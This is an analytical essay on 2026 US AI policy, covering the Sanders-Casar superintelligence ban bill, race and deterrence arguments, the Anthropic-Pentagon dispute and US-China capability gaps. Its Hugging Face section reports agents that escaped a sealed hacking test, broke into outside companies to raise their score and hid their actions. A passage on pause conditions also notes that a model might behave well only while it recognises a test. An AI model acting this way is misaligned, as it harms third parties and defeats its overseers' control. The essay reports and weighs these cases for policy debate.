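Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to stop development in the United States by law, without waiting for anyone else. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. In the press release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders said that people racing towards a cliff "don't just ease up on the gas pedal", apparently with Amodei in mind.

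The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which the release defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has written safety rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). They would also have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction.

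Sanders and Casar would also ban certain AI capabilities as warning signs of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar said the bill also bans "AI building AI". If Amodei is right that this has already begun across the industry, companies would have to stop a current practice, whereas Amodei's own speed limits would only keep AI from taking over that work completely.

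The definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* changed during September. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than exceeding people in most domains. The same day, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might count as artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have cited his statement as evidence that Astra met the definition.

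Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause applies to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, the calculations a computer performs during training. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The 2023 letter set no such threshold, so this pause is more clearly defined. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations, so the pause would also be stricter, starting below the level at which the 2023 signatories wanted to stop.

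Sanders's release does not mention the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or classified work. It says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. This wording may not cover the federal government, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes it, although "entity" might include it. The ban would in any case cover a contractor training a model for the Pentagon, and contractors build most of what the Pentagon uses.

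Roll Call and Scripps News both describe approval as a condition for releasing a model to the public, so the process might not cover models supplied only to the armed forces. The new department would also remove dangerous capabilities from models, including the ability to conduct "unauthorized cyberattacks". This would conflict with military use, because a model that can carry out an unauthorised attack can usually carry out an authorised one, and the National Security Agency was testing Mythos for authorised attacks.

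*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. It also says the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. According to Landes, Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and the two versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Bills that haven't passed expire when the Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. They would have a friendlier Congress, but Trump could veto the bill.

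Sanders wants other countries to eventually join the United States in stopping. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls in the meantime. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause before there is an international agreement.

Others would start with an agreement with China. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for one on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. He praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act, but didn't endorse their ban.

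### Why a race might endanger the country that runs it

Most of these people speak of a danger to humanity. A defence planner may be moved more by an argument about national security, and Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) make one in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to the wartime American project to build the atomic bomb. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state cannot use a system as a weapon if it cannot control it.
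2. If rivals expect the system to give its owner a decisive military advantage, they have a reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds.
3. A state racing to build such a system is therefore in danger from the system and from its rivals, and the danger grows as it gets closer to success.

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational and understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under these same assumptions, a government would try to stop a rival from finishing first. They add that a state in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds, and that a government that kept control might use its new power to escape democratic checks at home.

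The claim about control is true of only some systems. States sometimes use weapons that they control badly. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too. Hegseth explicitly accepted "imperfect alignment" in exchange for speed. This can be rational for a tool of limited power, but not for a system whose failure could harm the state more than its success could ever help. Superintelligence, if anyone can build it, would be that kind of system.

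The history of nuclear weapons gives mixed support to the claim about pre-emption. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it feared an Iraqi bomb. But American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, and nobody stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Large powers seem reluctant to bomb each other's projects openly, though secret sabotage seems more plausible.

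A supporter of acceleration can answer the argument by denying that the advantage would be decisive. Perhaps better models will make an army considerably stronger without letting it defeat a nuclear power, in which case they are worth having but rivals would not have enough reason to start a war to prevent them. This plausibly describes GenAI.mil. Trump would find this answer harder to give, since he holds that whoever wins AI wins. The argument is also a problem for Amodei, because Beijing may see a "commanding lead" as much like an attempt at dominance, even if the leading company is moving carefully.

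Katzke and Futerman conclude that rival states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears being left behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the better-known term "prisoner's dilemma" to competing companies, but in that situation each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

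Whether a state does better by holding back can depend on how likely its rival is to do the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state scores 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race. A state that races alone scores 6, because it wins but may lose control or provoke an attack, and a state that holds back alone scores 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the average score is 10p for holding back and 6p + 4(1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better when p is above one half. If holding back alone scores −8 instead, p has to be above three quarters. If racing alone scored 12, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better whatever the rival did. Much of the case for pausing therefore depends on whether winning alone is worse than stopping together, and then on whether inspectors could raise p.

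Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept much of this reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) but do not want a pause. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon. They expect that if one state bids aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage it, first through spying and cyberattacks on its training runs and in the worst case by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recommend that states make the threat clear, agree on how it would escalate, and put data centres away from cities.

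They think the threat of sabotage provides the restraint that others want from a treaty. They doubt that states would honour a moratorium, because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because nobody has a good way to verify compliance. Development would continue unless a state made a bid for dominance. They want the United States to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, make more of its own chips, and bring AI into its armed forces. A Pentagon official could agree with nearly all of this and still reject every proposal to slow down.

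But deterrence has some of the same problems as a treaty. Each side still has to find out what the other is doing inside its data centres and judge when ordinary progress has become a bid for dominance. A mistake leads to an accusation under a treaty, but could lead to an attack on another nuclear power under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scheme.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known evidence for the claim that control remains an unsolved problem came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a sealed environment. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, to try to raise their test score. Sanders said that more than 1,000 agents took part, communicated with one another and tried to hide what they had done. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026)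 reports that OpenAI later acknowledged access to four services besides Hugging Face, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models.

No one was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable group of agents that behaves just as badly. He fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own extrapolation, and he didn't show how he arrived at the timeframe.

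The obvious reply is that OpenAI needed a better-sealed test environment. Laboratories keep dangerous pathogens behind several barriers, and when one fails, they repair it, tighten the rules and continue their research. MeriTalk's account of the Meta case fits this view, since a configuration mistake had given the model internet access. Two bipartisan bills take a similar approach. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the incident, and released Astra about six weeks after disclosing the incident.

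I think this reply works for the July incident but less well for what armed forces want to do with the models. Better barriers would probably have kept the July agents inside the test environment. But the Pentagon wants agents that plan campaigns and operate on real networks, and a useful military agent has to leave the test environment at some point. Its behaviour then depends on what it has learned to pursue, which barriers don't change. The July agents pursued a score by unauthorised means, and developers would have to fix that too.

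### Whether the fear is science fiction

The argument for restraint requires only that a capable system pursue its assigned task in a way nobody wanted, and OpenAI's agents behaved this way toward real companies. Martell had compared the fears of Musk and Hinton to Skynet, and Trump made the same charge more crudely with the word "HOAX", but the argument does not depend on a system becoming conscious or deciding to exterminate people, as Skynet does.

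Martell's claim that a language model "does not reason" doesn't help much either. Intruders got into Hugging Face's systems, whether or not they can be said to reason. Martell may well have been right about the models of his time, and Amodei more or less agrees. But he had in mind programs that wrote text for a person to read, while the agents of 2026 run commands on computers.

The charge is partly right. Nobody has observed an AI system trying to disempower humanity, and Sanders's warnings about the end of humanity are predictions about machines that do not exist. The evidence from July is good support for stricter control of agents that can hack, but much weaker support for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which depends on a longer chain of guesses.

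### When to start again

Supporters of a pause have more trouble saying when it should end than why it should begin. The 2023 signatories asked for at least six months, but that period could end before anyone had solved the problem. Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, the pause ends when the new department has its staff and rules, whether or not anyone knows how to control the models by then. A president could shorten the pause by appointing people to write weak rules quickly, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

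A condition based on safety itself is more logical but harder to meet. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban superintelligence, which had more than 50,000 signatories, according to AI Safety Newsletter. The signatories would lift the ban once there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so. Scientists have disagreed for years about whether it can be built safely, and the signatories did not say how broad the consensus would have to be, so the ban might last indefinitely. Some signatories would be content with that, but a government that expects its rival to lose patience would not.

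Amodei avoids part of the difficulty because he never asks companies to stop. A company would hold back each model until outside evaluators confirm that the company has taken adequate time over it. But he doesn't specify in his three steps what result would be good enough, or what happens if a Chinese model catches up while the evaluators are still unsure.

A longer pause in training would also create a greater risk when it ended, because chipmakers would keep improving their products and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. A laboratory could then jump much further in a single training run than it could have before the pause, and would have less experience of the models in between. A limit on computing power that rose slowly would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to decide how fast to raise it.

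Supporters of a pause could strengthen their position by naming in advance the tests that would end it. For example, training could resume once independent teams had spent a set number of months trying to make a model break out or deceive its operators, and had failed. People would argue about whether the tests were hard enough, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Even so, generals and senators would at least know what had to happen before training could resume.

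## The case for developing the models but limiting their military use

People who want limits on military use accept that companies will keep building more capable models and that armed forces will buy them, but they would forbid or delay some uses. Unlike supporters of a pause, they don't have to say when training should restart. They disagree about who should set the limits. Some AI companies write them into their contracts. Some officers and defence analysts want the Pentagon to test each model properly before troops rely on it. Humanitarian organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want binding international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

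A company can set limits immediately, without anyone else's agreement. The biggest dispute over military limits so far began with a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

Most of the facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. The Pentagon later gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

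In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. Pentagon officials describe Anthropic as a more difficult negotiating partner than this suggests. They claim that it first presented 25 pages of restrictions, which took several contentious months to reduce to two, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

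Amodei explained both refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude could not yet operate lethal weapons reliably enough on its own, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

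Anthropic's two limits still allowed many uses of its models in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. This presumably did not count as fully autonomous warfare because people still approved the strikes.

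### The ultimatum

Hegseth's January strategy required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he added that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles.

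He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later said these threats contradicted each other, since using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

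Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told every military contractor to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

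Michael wrote the formal justification on 2 March, after both announcements. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during operations, that it had become hostile in the press, and that it wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later based the last charge on a December meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at that meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If they proposed this, it was a bad idea, because an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's permission. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms.

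Michael also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here". It is hard to believe he seriously expected sabotage from a company he was about to sign a contract with.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit heard the second case and refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a financial loss to one company against having courts manage how the military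 obtained AI during a war, MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports.

The final rulings also differed. Lin decided for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit decided for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. This is partly because the cases involved different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system, while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*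 (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the California ruling.

The two courts do conflict on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and based this partly on Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance". Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

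The judges also emphasised different facts about Claude. Lin found that the limits in the Pentagon's version were purely contractual, and that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model once it runs on a military system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had such access. Katsas stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude through training, and that these had already stopped government users from completing tasks, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both accounts can be true, because a model that Anthropic can no longer alter still keeps the behaviour it learned in training, and the company could train the next one differently.

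Katsas feared that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The evidence for this fear is thin. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

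Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She thought Congress had meant to stop saboteurs such as foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The complaint has some merit, because all the large developers train their models to refuse some requests. A defence secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no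 milder measure would do, but Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing that month.

### Moving off Claude

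While the lawyers argued, the Pentagon looked for replacements. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May it increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind the others. He was probably right, but a department with several suppliers also loses much less when one of them declines a job, so adding suppliers made the ban on Anthropic less necessary.

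The ban proved hard to carry out. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In mid-July the Air Force told major contractors to remove them from software for weapons and control systems by that date or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told the contractors to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for the time being. A Pentagon official told reporters that the reprieve was temporary and the department-wide order was absolute.

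On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of classified systems had moved to other models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Maven had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The National Security Agency was still allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two limits in the court record, and his account is hard to reconcile with Central Command's use of Claude against Iran.

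### Who should decide

The America First Policy Institute, a research group close to Trump, made the best argument for the Pentagon in the D.C. case and summarises it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The institute argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights, and that a vendor who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. The 2023 pause letter had made a similar complaint about technology executives, for quite different ends.

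This argument also has a practical side. If eight suppliers each wrote their own list of forbidden uses, an officer would have to remember which jobs each model was allowed to do, perhaps during a battle. Asking only whether an action is lawful is simpler, and military lawyers already do that.

Anthropic replies that a supplier often knows better than its customer where a model fails. Hegseth's comparison with Raytheon partly supports this. A missile maker doesn't choose the targets, but it tells the air force how far the missile flies and in what conditions it works, and a sensible commander takes those limits into account. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. It should therefore lapse once tests show that a model is reliable enough, and the Pentagon can run those tests itself.

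His objection to surveillance is harder to defend as technical advice. He worried that Claude would gather too much by mistake, but he worried more that it would conduct surveillance effectively. Anthropic has no special authority on how much a government should know about its citizens, so here it has to rely on the claim that the law has fallen behind the technology.

### A hard case: data the government can buy

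Data brokers sell records of where phones have been, what their owners bought and which websites they visited. Without hacking anyone or tapping a phone, a military agency could buy such records for millions of Americans and use a language model to link them into a profile of each person, showing where they sleep, where they worship and which protests they attended.

Much of this could be lawful. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy and use commercial location data. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying many such records without a court order, but it never became law. Other rules limit what military agencies may collect about Americans, but the executive branch wrote many of them and can rewrite them.

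A Pentagon lawyer could say that Congress had the chance to forbid such purchases and didn't, so a company should not use a contract to impose a ban that its allies failed to get through Congress. Some of these searches are also clearly useful. An agency looking for a phone that has visited four secret bases and a foreign embassy, for example, would have to search the records of many innocent people. Whether that counts as "mass surveillance" depends on the definition, and an analyst can't stop to negotiate one with the supplier.

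But a bill's failure is weak evidence that Congress approves of everything the bill would have prevented. When people had to read the records, labour was so expensive that an agency could study only a few citizens closely, which protected everyone else. A language model removes most of that protection, though no one voted to remove it. The people in the records are also unlikely to find out that they are being studied, so they can't easily sue or complain to their representatives.

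On this view, Anthropic is right about the law, but that is mainly a reason for Congress to write a better law. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for legislation because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and depends on officials to keep their word. Officials who would rather not give their word can take the work to another company, as Lin said they were entitled to do. Hegseth therefore exaggerated Anthropic's power when he spoke of a veto, as does anyone who counts on such contract terms to protect the public.

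### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic. In July it said that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits are at least as strict as the two that Hegseth rejected.

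OpenAI's limits may largely restate what law and Pentagon policy already forbid, in which case they fit the "all lawful uses" rule and add little to it. Or they may go further, in which case the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it punished another company for requesting. Amodei took the first view, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was writing about a rival on the day it won the business. The contracts' definitions of words such as "mass" and "direct" matter more than either company's summary.

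Google and xAI also supply the Pentagon and have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include it. If they were among the vendors he had in mind in February, neither had asked for limits like Anthropic's by then.

Competition makes it hard for companies to keep limits on military use. A company that refuses a use loses the contract to one that allows it, and the Pentagon does the same thing with a different model. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, which would also bind its competitors.

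### Testing before fielding

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) showed in May that some military leaders shared the company executives' caution. Officers have a strong practical reason for it, because a commander answers for what a unit strikes and cannot pass the blame to a program.

Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to adopt AI widely and think Hegseth was right to clear away old rules. They call this only half the job, because the department has not added testers, trained staff and legal experts as fast as it has added suppliers.

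The best argument for this position is that testing helps adoption. If nobody has worked out how a model fails before it reaches a unit, the unit will find out for itself, stop trusting the model and work around it. The Pentagon would then gain nothing from having fielded it quickly.

They also argue that the old practice of testing a system once and using it for years won't work for generative AI, which does many tasks and changes constantly. According to evidence in the Anthropic case, a deployed Claude model stays fixed until a newly trained model replaces it, so the Pentagon has to test a series of different models rather than one that keeps changing. If each of eight suppliers released a new model every four months, testers would face 24 a year, or about one every two weeks, and the 30-day rule would apply to each.

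The Pentagon tests models before approving them, but an official told reporters, as a sign of agility, that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That is very little time to evaluate a general-purpose model, unless the testers had it earlier. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it named no office to do the work and provided no money. They add that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The delay could have many causes and is by itself weak evidence about testing.

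The Pentagon's own case against Anthropic weakened one possible objection from supporters of faster adoption, that no test finds everything and troops may need a new model now. Michael warned of hidden biases in Claude, but Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's tests would miss them. Tests that could catch such biases would have given the Pentagon less reason to fear Claude. Without them, it has little basis for trusting the models that replaced Claude, since it conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

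### Binding rules on autonomous weapons

Contract terms bind one company, and testing can show only whether a weapon does what its owner wants. Humanitarian organisations are also concerned with what the owner should be allowed to do with it. In 2021 the ICRC asked governments to adopt a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict or understand. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit where, for how long and against what kinds of target they could operate, and would require human supervision. In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly urged governments to conclude such an agreement by 2026.

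Their case rests on judgements that the laws of war already require. An attacker has to tell a fighter from a civilian, notice when a soldier is surrendering, and decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. These decisions depend on the circumstances at the time, and somebody must be responsible for them. When a weapon selects a target hours after launch, the person who launched it may not know whom it will kill. Greater accuracy would reduce mistakes, but nobody would have decided to kill that particular person.

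American law contains no general ban on fully autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defence secretary can rewrite it. Permission for "all lawful uses" could therefore come to include them without a vote in Congress.

Armed forces have a good case for letting some systems fire without waiting for a human decision. A ship under attack by a dozen missiles may have to fire back faster than a person can decide. The ICRC's proposal would restrict such defences but not ban them, because they fire at objects rather than people. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the same drone can wait for an operator's command or attack by itself, depending on its software, and an inspector cannot tell which by looking at it. A government that expected its enemy to cheat might keep the autonomous software ready, even if it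 preferred never to use it.

A treaty could also fail to cover most of what language models now do in war. Claude helped Central Command produce about 1,000 targets in a day, an average of one every 86 seconds. If an officer approved each one, even with time for little more than a glance, the system was not fully autonomous under Anthropic's terms or the ICRC's definition. Rules that required a person to have enough time and information to reject a target would cover this case, but they would also slow the military down, so commanders who value the speed would resist them.

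## Whether rivals would keep going, and what a pause would cost

Sherman's 2023 objection and Stanley's 2026 remark about "unilateral disarmament" both rest on the prediction that Chinese laboratories would keep going during an American pause. (Russia worries the Pentagon too, but no Russian developer has come close to the leading models.) This prediction has never been tested, because the American laboratories have never all stopped. The effect of Chinese laboratories continuing would depend largely on how far behind they are, which is easier to measure.

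### China and GPT-4 in 2023

The 2023 signatories wanted to halt training above the level of GPT-4, and probably no Chinese laboratory was near that level at the time. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability index, and every leading model on it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap probably came just after GPT-4's release.

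The search company Baidu, however, claimed in October 2023 that its new model, Ernie 4.0, was as good as GPT-4. Even if that was true, Baidu had taken seven months to catch up, and a six-month pause starting with the letter would have ended a few weeks before Ernie 4.0 came out. The letter's terms would also have allowed Baidu to match GPT-4. Chinese laboratories would not have stopped in 2023, but little of their work would have fallen under the pause. A pause would have let them narrow the gap somewhat without overtaking.

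The Sanders bill's limit of 10^25 operations would affect China differently from the letter's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that four Chinese models of 2025 (DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B) were each trained with between 4.0 and 4.8 × 10^24 operations, about a fifth of its figure for GPT-4. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, because developers everywhere have learned to get more out of each operation. A worldwide limit of 10^25 would not have covered any of the four models, but it would have covered Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Max if Epoch AI's estimate for that model, which it labels speculative, is right.

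### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also measure the gap. They and Epoch AI use similar methods to convert a difference in scores into months. They find the American model that a Chinese model matches and count the months between the two releases.

In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers both models but tests only their hacking skills. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, alter and run them. The best American models are closed, so users can reach them only through services run by the developer or its partners.

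| Measured by | Comparison | Gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average | General index |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | General index |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | 8 months | Five fields |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the best American models | About 6 months; about 4 in cyber | Four fields |
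| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and the best closed models | 4 to 7 months | Cyber only |

CAISI uses the results of all the tests to estimate each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ. Its statistical model puts the chance that a model solves a task at 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. By this measure, V4 Pro was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

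A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scoring scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in that comparison, 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 times in 100.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three sets of contest mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's scores. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results.

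The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed China losing ground, whereas an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. CAISI's next evaluation partly supports this objection, since GLM-5.2 matched an American model only six months older. But nobody in this argument disputes that the American models were ahead. CAISI had also found DeepSeek's models behind in 2025, and it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model when it was released that November, improved only modestly on an earlier DeepSeek model.

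UK AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated break-ins, which a model must plan and carry out from start to finish, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives less weight to the second comparison because it has fewer simulations. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 showed a gap of six to ten months, so open models seem to have been catching up at hacking.

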